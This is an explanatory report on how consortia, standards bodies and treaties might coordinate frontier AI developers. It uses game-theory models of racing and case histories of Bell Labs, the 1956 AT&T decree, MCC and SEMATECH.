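# Consortia, Standards Bodies and International Agreements as Models for Coordinating AI Development

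## What problems are joint institutions for AI meant to solve?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These are known as frontier models, and the companies as frontier developers. The developers compete for customers, staff, chips and investment, and their governments compete for economic and military advantage. These rivals still share some interests. For example, an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, and people may not believe a developer that vouches for its own model's safety. Joint institutions are the organisations and agreements through which rivals pursue such interests while still competing. Governments and industries have built them for semiconductors, nuclear power, particle physics and arms control, and since 2023 they have set up several for AI.

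People often use "coordination" to refer to four different problems: research that is too expensive for one party, safety knowledge that benefits everyone but that too few will fund, a lack of common tests and definitions, and racing between developers. The distinction matters because the parties' interests conflict much more in some of these problems than in others. Agreeing on a common test may take little more than a committee and a document, but developers who are racing need some way to detect violations of any agreement they make.

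### Costs, safety research and common tests

Cost is the easiest of these problems to understand. European states pooled their money to build the particle accelerators at CERN, near Geneva, and US chipmakers shared manufacturing research through a consortium called SEMATECH. Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 40 to each of five firms. No firm will pay for it alone, but if they split the bill, each pays 20 and comes out 20 ahead. Each firm would still rather let the other four pay, which economists call free riding, but the firms that pay can keep the results from any firm that doesn't.

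That remedy works badly for safety research. If a developer finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, the public is safest when every other developer has the method too. Most of the benefit then goes to people who did not pay for the research. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives further reasons to expect companies to spend too little on safety. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought the product. And a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits does less to deter it from risking the largest disasters.

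How large the shortfall might be depends on how much safety is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates this from what people will pay to avoid other risks of death, which implies about $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. The result depends on an assumption about how much risk the money would remove, which nobody knows.

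Agreeing on common tests is a different sort of problem, because the parties mostly want the same thing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classes standard-setting as a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others. Two developers might each prefer the test on which their own models score well, and they may argue for years about which to adopt. Once they settle on one, though, neither gains by leaving it, so the agreement needs no enforcement. The technical problem is harder. Askell and colleagues point out that even specialists struggle to measure the safety of a neural network, so an industry can agree on a test that measures the wrong thing.

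### The racing problem in numbers

Racing means that a developer takes less care because its rivals may do so first. Some developers describe their own position this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to race. The numbers represent how well each does, with A's result first.

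| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and racing. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 3 by being careful and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

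Trust alone does not make care the better choice here. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care then brings A 3*p* on average, and racing brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is larger for every value of *p*. Trust can help only if the payoffs change first. If the loss of a big customer cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2, care would be the better choice whenever A thought B more likely than not to be careful. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, each of which corresponds to *p* or to a payoff in the table: more trust (*p*), a better result when both are careful (the 3), a smaller loss for a careful developer whose rival races (the 0), a smaller prize for racing alone (the 5), and a worse result when both race (the 1). They also note that developers can be careful together and still compete. Two firms can follow the same safety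 rules and compete on everything else.

Repetition is another way out. Suppose A and B play round after round, and each follows a harsh rule: be careful until the other races, then race for ever. Let *w* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. Staying careful is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Racing now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Care is at least as good when

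3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a weight of 0.6, care is worth 7.5 and racing 6.5. At 0.4, care is worth 5 and racing about 5.7. The weight reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A weight above the threshold does not guarantee care, because racing is still the best reply if each developer expects the other to race.

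The calculation also assumes that each developer sees at once what the other has done. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the racer collects 5 twice and the necessary weight rises to about 0.71. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this delay in a fuller model, where two firms set their own speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Firms are "pacing" when they let capabilities grow no faster than safety. The threat of a future race can keep both firms pacing only if each earns more when both pace than when both race. Even then, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down once firms can hide their internal progress for longer than a certain time, because a firm that cheats builds a lasting lead before its rival can respond. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

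*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave this way. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. Among 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's previous move had been unsafe, other things equal. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but that result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these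 patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too.

Inspection can deter racing even when developers don't expect to deal with each other again. Suppose an inspector catches a racing developer with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*. Racing against a careful rival yields 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, so care is at least as good when *q* × *F* is 2 or more. Against a rival that races, the gain is only 1, so the same penalty is more than enough. An inspector who catches half of all breaches needs a penalty of 4, and one who catches a tenth needs 20. Weak inspection therefore requires penalties so heavy that firms and governments may doubt anyone would impose them.

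### What the two-player game leaves out

The example assumes that no single round ends the contest. If a developer believes that the next model will settle it, later rounds count for almost nothing and the weight falls below 0.5. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that case. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster is. Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own or its rival's skill. If cutting safety matters as much as skill and losing to a rival is as bad as disaster, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster. If losing is only half as bad as disaster, the chance drops to zero.

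More surprisingly, telling the teams how skilled everyone is raises the chance from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that openness helps, and the results differ because of timing. Their firms can respond to a breach after they see it, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how much safety they need to give up. It is unsettled how far AI resembles a single winner-take-all contest. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint speculative, and companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, they add.

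AI also has more than two developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the 50% chance of disaster with two teams rises to 80% with five, although more teams can lower the danger if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks), even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Mergers would help in some versions of their model, but they could conflict with laws meant to keep companies competing.

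Disagreement about how dangerous AI is may be the most awkward problem to leave out. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, works out when a party would rather build a superhuman AI alone than see everyone hold back. If winning is worth *W*, catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and holding back is worth zero, building alone is better only while the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). When catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Above it, the situation becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it is sure the other will hold back too. A government that puts the danger at 20% then needs only reassurance, while one that puts it at 2% will cheat unless somebody stops it, even if both have signed the same agreement.

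The nine-to-one ratio is open to dispute. A reader of the post objected that a leader who hopes AI will greatly extend their own life may value winning far more. States may also care mainly about their lead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and under that formula a country that pauses alone always loses. President Trump took a similar position in September 2026, rejecting calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

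### Six types of institution and four tests

Firms and governments have tried six main types of institution against these problems.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single funded laboratory | One sponsor pays a permanent research staff to work on long-term problems under one management. | Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T |
| Research consortium | Separate firms, institutes or states fund and run shared work while staying independent. | SEMATECH |
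| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry runs or funds a body that sets rules for its members and checks or punishes breaches. | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States |
| Standards body | An organisation writes agreed technical specifications, tests or management rules for others to adopt. | The International Organization for Standardization |
| Intergovernmental laboratory | Several governments jointly own and pay for a research centre under a treaty. | CERN |
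| Inspected treaty | States accept binding limits and let inspectors check that they keep them. | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency |

Laboratories and consortia mainly address cost and underfunded safety research, and standards bodies mainly address the lack of common tests. Self-regulatory organisations and treaties with inspections address racing, because only these two types are designed to check compliance and punish violations. Plans for AI often combine these types. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes four bodies: a commission to build expert agreement about risks, an organisation to set international standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research.

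Four tests show how well an institution of any type has done:

1. Did it produce useful technical work? A laboratory can pass on this alone.
2. Did members change their behaviour? Companies often sign up to what they were already doing, so the comparison has to be with what they would have done anyway.
3. Could it detect and punish breaches? In the example above, the chance of detection times the penalty had to reach 2. Real cases rarely come with such figures, but it is usually possible to find out whether inspectors had access and whether anyone ever paid a price.
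4. Did it include the parties that mattered? Two developers who restrain each other perfectly can still lose to a third who never joined, and if they expect that, they may not restrain themselves for long.

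## What did Bell Labs achieve, and under what conditions?

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, a regulated telephone monopoly. It was not a consortium, so it had no rivals pooling their money and no members whose conduct it could check. It still serves as a model for AI because it paid scientists to work for years on problems with no obvious product, which competing firms find hard to do, and other companies then built on many of the results. They could do so largely because the US government was suing AT&T at the time.

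### How a telephone monopoly paid for research

AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, set up Bell Labs in 1925 and each owned half of it, according to Wikipedia's *Nokia Bell Labs*. Bell Labs, its two owners and AT&T's local telephone companies made up the Bell System. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 the Bell System controlled 98% of US long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones. The local companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for its technology. Western Electric therefore paid Bell Labs to develop particular products, while the telephone companies funded its basic research through a licence fee taken from their revenue.

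Regulation made this income unusually safe. The authorities let AT&T earn a set rate of return, so it had little to gain by cutting research. From 1966 to 1982 the Bell System spent a steady 2–3% of its turnover on research and development. Bell Labs employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers in 1950, and its total staff grew from 6,000 that year to 15,000 in 1965.

Bell Labs could therefore afford research that produced nothing useful. In 1925 nobody knew which sciences would help telephony, so the laboratory's first head of research planned to cover everything from metallurgy to psychology. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. The laboratory's wide-ranging research also produced the transistor, the solar cell, the laser, information theory (the mathematics of communication) and the Unix operating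 system. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) counts nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing, for work done there.

AT&T was often slow to use the research it had funded. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared customers would make fewer calls if they worried about being recorded. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, argues that a monopoly could fund basic research partly because it could space out the release of disruptive products in this way and protect its returns.

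### The transistor

A transistor switches or amplifies electric current. It replaced the vacuum tube, which was bulky and often burned out. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley built the first working transistor at Bell Labs in 1947. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) traces how it reached other companies. In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day symposium for more than 100 people from almost 40 firms. Its engineers explained how the device worked and how to manufacture it, including practical know-how that patents rarely contain. More than 30 firms then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. The royalty was originally 5% of the selling price, so the advance covered a firm's first $500,000 of transistor sales. Bell cut the rate to 2% in 1953.

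Bell had more than one reason to keep licence prices low. The government had sued AT&T in 1949 under antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and agreements between competitors that limit trade. High prices would have drawn attention to AT&T's market power. Some of Bell's engineers also expected outsiders to make the transistor cheaper and more reliable, which would help Bell too.

Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended Bell Labs' transistor symposium for a small licensee called Centralab. Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed the patents and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. To find out whether such successes were typical, Nagler and colleagues compared 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. A new patent has to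 cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. Once licensing began, the transistor patents gained extra citations from other companies equal to about 135% of the comparison group's average.

Firms that had attended Bell's symposia increased their citations of its transistor patents proportionally far more than other firms did, though this may be because the most interested firms were the ones that attended. About two-thirds of the extra citations came from firms that had not attended, which could still learn from the patents and from books in which Bell published the symposium's contents. Citations did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, which suggests that access and instruction mattered more than price. The comparison with other patents is imperfect because no others of the period were much like the transistor's, but Nagler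 and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared different industries' citations to the same transistor patents. They could not tell whether licensing caused new inventions or only made them happen sooner.

### The 1956 decree and its measured effects

The government's lawsuit originally sought to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole, and the Attorney General asked AT&T to propose concessions "with no real injury" to itself. In January 1956, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost any applicant and later patents at reasonable royalties. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Bell also had to stay out of every business except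 telecommunications.

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure how free licensing affects invention. They took the Bell patents published before the lawsuit began, so the case could not have influenced what Bell patented, and found matches for 4,533 of them among 70,180 patents from other companies. Each match had the same year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate. In 1955, when news of a settlement was spreading, they began citing the Bell patents more than the matched ones, and this continued until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

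By one estimate, each Bell patent would have drawn 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960 without the decree, and the decree added 0.020, or about 17%. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to about 940 extra citations over six years. Citations from young and small firms and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from all others by 6%. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA already had licensing deals with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new. Their citations did not rise, so a general boom in Bell's fields is unlikely to explain the increase among other companies.

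The 17% figure comes from the 2017 working paper. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reports a lasting increase in innovation but, like the working paper, finds it only outside telecommunications. In 1956 a start-up could use a Bell patent to build a hearing aid or a computer and sell it to anyone. But if it built a telephone, Bell's local companies refused to connect it to their network, so a free licence was worth little because the firm could not reach customers.

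More than half of Bell's patents were used mainly in other industries, where Bell did not compete and which the decree now barred it from entering. According to Competition Policy International (2019), some writers also credit the decree with the success of Unix. Much of the public benefit from Bell's research therefore came from fields where AT&T had no business to protect.

### What the 1984 break-up did to the funding

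The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and the suit led to the company's break-up. From January 1984, seven independent regional companies ran the local networks, while AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) notes that the break-up ended the licence fee from the local companies. AT&T now had to pay for basic research itself while competing for customers. The local companies also bought a larger share of their equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

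Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in Bell Labs' staff or funding after the break-up, but he expected competition to make the laboratory more secretive and doubted that its funding would stay stable. A 1989 *Fortune* article that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote put AT&T's research and development budget at $2.7 billion in 1988, up from about $2 billion at the break-up. In the 1990s, Bell Labs scaled back fundamental science in favour of applied projects and business goals. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* described a recovery by the end of that decade under a new parent company, Lucent, and argued that basic research had survived.

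Innovation in the industry as a whole grew faster. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not, and found that US patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% after the break-up (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's successor companies filed 24% fewer patents than the model predicts if Bell had stayed whole, but more patents in the most-cited tenth of their field. The 19% rise also supports the earlier explanation of why free licences had failed in telecommunications, since invention there picked up once the companies running the local networks no longer had a reason to shut out Bell's competitors. However, the data stop in 1990, before the cuts to fundamental science, and patent counts are a poor measure of research that takes decades to become useful.

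### What carries over to safety research

Bell Labs also produced knowledge about reliability. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric who moved to the new laboratory in 1925, devised the control chart, a way to tell a real fault in a manufacturing process from ordinary chance variation. Suppose a factory normally turns out 4% faulty parts and inspects 400 at a time. Chance alone typically moves the result by about one percentage point, the standard deviation. Shewhart's rule is to look for a cause only when a result is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means below 1% or above 7%. Shewhart published the method in a 1931 book, and any manufacturer could then use it.

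AT&T had a strong reason to pay for such work because it owned the network, so when a part from Western Electric failed, the Bell System paid for the repair. An AI developer would avoid much of the losses from an unsafe model, so a shared safety laboratory would need either a sponsor that bears those losses, as a government or an insurer might, or a rule that makes developers pay for them.

The patent evidence suggests that a duty to share can spread useful knowledge without ending the research behind it. Bell's patenting grew only slightly more slowly after 1956 than that of comparable companies. But Bell had a guaranteed return, and it could still charge for new patents. A developer that had no guaranteed return and had to give away every new safety method might well spend less on developing such methods.

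A duty modelled on the decree would also have to cover more than patents. A method for catching deception in a model may exist only as unpublished code and staff experience, so the developer would need to publish it and teach others to use it, as Bell did in 1952. Outside researchers would need access to advanced models as well. Without it, they would be much like the firm with a free telephone patent and no way to connect its telephones.

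### Are AI companies the new Bell Labs?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos and the Trump administration all want to recreate Bell Labs, according to Quartz. One of Quartz's examples is Periodic Labs, which has raised more than $300 million to build AI systems that run physical experiments. That money came from a funding round, whereas Bell Labs received a share of the country's telephone revenue every year for almost six decades.

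The essay *The Next Bell Labs* compares AT&T's monopoly income with the computing power now concentrated at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The comparison describes who can do the research, but it is weaker as an account of funding because computing power is mostly an expense rather than a source of income. AT&T's customers paid their bills whether or not its physicists found anything, while an AI developer must keep persuading customers and investors to pay for the next model. This pressure affects which research gets done. Dubach (2026) argues in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that too much AI money goes to chatbots and too little to science, and estimates that training AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost less than $1 million.

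*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the founders of both companies set out to protect the public from unrestrained corporate AI, and that market incentives then turned the companies towards protecting value for investors. If that is right, the AI companies have more in common with AT&T after its 1984 breakup than with the AT&T monopoly that funded the transistor. Strong competition gives them reasons for secrecy, and no decree requires them to license their discoveries.

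A government could try to recreate the old conditions by giving one company a protected monopoly over frontier AI. That would end the race between domestic developers, though not the one between countries. It would also bring back a monopoly's power to exclude competitors and withhold inventions. Someone who wants AI capabilities to advance more slowly might accept this, but safety methods could also spread slowly.

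In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research* (1991), Noll thought it was no longer fair for AT&T to bear most of the industry's research costs. He suggested instead a national institute for long-term research, funded by a tax on the gross revenue of every telephone service provider. Because the tax would be compulsory, companies could not free-ride on each other's contributions as they can in a voluntary consortium.

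## Did research consortia among competing firms work?

Rivals in a research consortium share what is usually called pre-competitive research but still compete on products. The best-documented consortia were in the chip and computer industries: Japan's VLSI project (1976–1980), the US Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC, from 1982) and SEMATECH (from 1987). SEMATECH's members kept funding it after its public subsidy ended, while MCC's members gradually withdrew. It is much harder to show that any of the three affected its industry's commercial success.

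### The Japanese project and the first American response

Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together under Japan's trade and industry ministry on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means packing very large numbers of transistors onto one chip. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the cost at about 70 billion yen over four years, of which the government paid 29 billion, or 41%. An account from the National Academies gives the government's share as 60% and adds that the companies had to repay it if the technology made money. The five companies and a state laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory, but most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories.

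The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* credits the programme with Japan's lead in memory chips in the 1980s. That is hard to check, because the five firms might have caught up on their own. American companies found the example convincing anyway, and ten of them set up MCC. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, each paid a one-time fee of $500,000 for shares in the for-profit organisation. Its researchers worked on chip packaging, software engineering, computer-aided design and artificial intelligence.

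Members soon began to leave MCC. The Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* (1987) reported that Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal would leave by the end of the year. According to Washington Technology's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994), shareholders began to seriously doubt their return on investment in 1987–88. Private support peaked at more than $60 million a year in the late 1980s and had fallen by more than half by 1994, while government funding rose from nothing to over $10 million. In 2000, MCC's board voted to dissolve the consortium.

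Some members joined without a clear idea of what they wanted. The computer company NCR paid $100,000 to enter MCC's programme on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, although it had never done research in the field. Little more than a year later, NCR officials admitted in The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture* that they had been hasty. A company with no expertise in a field may also struggle to use what a consortium discovers.

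### How SEMATECH changed its plan

SEMATECH began with a narrower problem. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said at a meeting of the National Academies that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many silicon wafers as American plants in the same time with the same equipment. Fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed the consortium in 1987, after Congress had eased antitrust limits on joint research. The Defense Department feared dependence on foreign chips and agreed to match the members' money with up to $100 million a year.

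*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms of membership in SEMATECH. Each firm paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million therefore paid 5%, and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Small companies complained that they could not afford to join. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the 400 technical employees at its site in Austin, Texas, for between 6 and 30 months each. At first only members could license the results, and other US firms had to wait two years. A member could leave on two years' notice and could do any research it liked in-house.

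SEMATECH's original plan was to develop advanced manufacturing processes in Austin and pass them to its members. Its goal was world leadership in chip manufacturing by 1993, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). SEMATECH bought equipment, tested it on its own production lines and worked on etching finer circuits into silicon. But the members also competed with each other on manufacturing processes. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the members spent far more on developing their own processes than SEMATECH spent on process development, and that they would not commit their best engineers to the joint effort.

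Meanwhile, US companies that made chipmaking machines were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The nine largest in the world had all been American in 1980, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese. SEMATECH therefore began paying US suppliers to improve their machines. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. Rival chipmakers could agree on this work more easily because they all wanted more reliable machines and none had to tell the others how it would use them.

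Non-members could benefit too, because suppliers wanted to sell to everyone. SEMATECH tried to prevent this by barring suppliers from selling the new equipment to non-members for a year. Non-members and suppliers objected, and in late 1991 SEMATECH dropped the ban, though members kept the right to buy first. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993. They complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing better processes and was giving money to equipment companies instead.

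Some of that money was wasted. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, GCA, a US maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, closed despite a $75 million investment.

SEMATECH also helped write the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a shared forecast of the industry's needs and the obstacles to meeting them. A roadmap lets a supplier invest in a new machine knowing that chipmakers expect to want it. The analyst Dan Hutcheson, quoted by MIT Technology Review (2011), likened the process to crowdsourcing the choice of the next technology. When one method of printing circuits proved too expensive in the 1990s, SEMATECH helped develop the alternative that became standard.

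In 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to do without federal money, and the last appropriation came in fiscal 1996. By then the government had contributed $848 million and members $863 million, according to SEMATECH (1997).

### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how membership affected research spending. They followed 71 US firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 founding members, and measured each firm's research spending as a share of sales. They adjusted for the firm's usual level, its previous year's spending, its age and industry-wide changes. In most versions of the analysis, members' research spending as a share of sales was 1 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the comparison with non-members would predict.

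In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. If membership lowered research spending by 1.4 percentage points of sales, they would otherwise have spent about $2.5 billion. The reduction would then be about $300 million a year, or 12% of the members' research and 9% of the industry's. Members' average research spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' average rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

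A reduction like this can be good or bad. Suppose ten firms would each have spent $10 million solving the same problem. If a consortium solves it once for $10 million, each firm pays $1 million, saving them $90 million in total without losing any knowledge. But total spending would also fall by $90 million if each firm cut its budget to $1 million and relied on the others to solve the problem, which might then never be solved. Irwin and Klenow favour the first explanation, that members stopped duplicating research. Faster productivity growth among members would have suggested that SEMATECH also added to useful research, but the paper's productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether it did.

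In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) obtained some of the original study's data, found errors, and could not reproduce many of the results. One effect published as a fall of about one percentage point was actually a hundredth of a point, although they did reproduce a fall of about 1.5 points when they gave larger firms more weight. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data made the estimates less precise. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this result could not establish the reason for the reduction or whether the subsidy was justified. Sharing can also increase research, because two firms that split the cost of the early stages may each find it worth developing a product that they would otherwise have abandoned.

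### Did SEMATECH rescue the US chip industry?

US chipmakers overtook their Japanese rivals in world market share in 1992. SEMATECH's final report gave most of the credit to its members' employees but credited the consortium with the equipment suppliers' recovery. It also compared the government's $848 million contribution with the $34.7 billion that member companies paid in taxes. That comparison means little, since the companies would have paid much of the tax without SEMATECH.

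Irwin and Klenow point to other causes: a weaker dollar, a trade agreement that had limited Japanese competition, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. The timing also suggests that SEMATECH was not the main cause, because profits started to recover in 1988, only months after it opened. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress* described new strength among chipmakers in 1989 but continued weakness among their suppliers, so the chipmakers were recovering before most of SEMATECH's money for suppliers had been spent.

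The case that SEMATECH helped American equipment suppliers is stronger. Executives at member firms told government auditors that SEMATECH had led them to buy more American equipment. Jerry Hutcheson, head of the market research firm VLSI Research, concluded in 1992 that SEMATECH must have driven the rise in the suppliers' market share. These are informed opinions, though, and nobody compared the suppliers with a similar group that received no help.

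Flamm and Wang report that SEMATECH's members paid more after the subsidy ended than they had before, which is the most persuasive evidence that the consortium was useful. It later admitted foreign companies, and by the early 2000s five of its 13 members were foreign. MCC's private funding, by contrast, had fallen. Two cases are too few to establish why the consortia's funding differed, but SEMATECH had a specific problem to solve and changed its programme when members would not share what the first plan required.

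### What made Japanese consortia more productive

The best statistical evidence comes from Japan. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 government-sponsored consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, so the earlier VLSI project is not included. They counted members' patents in the fields each consortium was meant to advance. Many firms had joined several consortia, so the researchers could compare the same firm's results across them.

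The researchers measured how close two firms were technologically by comparing their patents. Suppose one firm has three patents in optics and four in circuits, and another has four in optics and three in circuits. Multiplying the two firms' counts in each field and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing that by √(3² + 4²) × √(4² + 3²), which is 25, gives a score of 0.96. Firms with no field in common score 0, and firms with the same mix of patents score 1. The researchers also counted how often members sold in the same product markets and used a survey of research managers to rate how basic each consortium's research was.

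Firms patented more when the other members of their consortium were technologically close to them and when the research was more basic. Direct competition between members seemed to reduce the benefit, but this result was not statistically significant in the strictest test, and the estimate changed sign in the smaller set of consortia with survey answers. Larger budgets made little measurable difference. In the most careful comparison with non-participants, joining a consortium raised a firm's US patents by only about 5%.

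Members also kept some work to themselves. In many consortia, the patents that came directly from joint work belonged to the consortium rather than to its members. Participants' lead over other firms in patenting shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when the typical consortium was ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms delayed patenting useful discoveries until they could own the patents. In interviews, firms said they often ran parallel research in-house when a technology looked commercially promising.

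SEMATECH is an exception to the finding about basic research. About 80% of its research funds went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Members may accept applied work when it improves something they all buy. Patent counts can be a misleading measure of success. ASET, a Japanese consortium intended as a second VLSI laboratory, applied for 246 patents in its first phase, but the National Academies report that its projects received little appreciation.

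### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

These studies are about chips and patents, so they apply to AI only by analogy. They suggest asking, for any safety project, whether the result would help a rival sell a better model and whether taking part would require a developer to reveal how it trains its models.

Some work looks safe to share on both counts. Developers could jointly fund better ways to protect model files from theft, a common format for reporting accidents, or software that lets researchers examine a model's internal workings. They could also pay third-party evaluators to build better tests, much as SEMATECH paid equipment makers. Each developer could then run the tests without showing its rivals the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing joint body of developers, could organise such work.

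Other safety research is harder to separate from the product. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but customers will also pay for it. A rival could use research on how dangerous abilities grow with compute to decide where to invest. Competitors could learn what is possible even from a list of the dangerous tasks that an unreleased model can perform. Developers are likely to guard such findings as SEMATECH's members guarded their manufacturing processes, and they may pay dues to a consortium that depends on them without sending it their best researchers.

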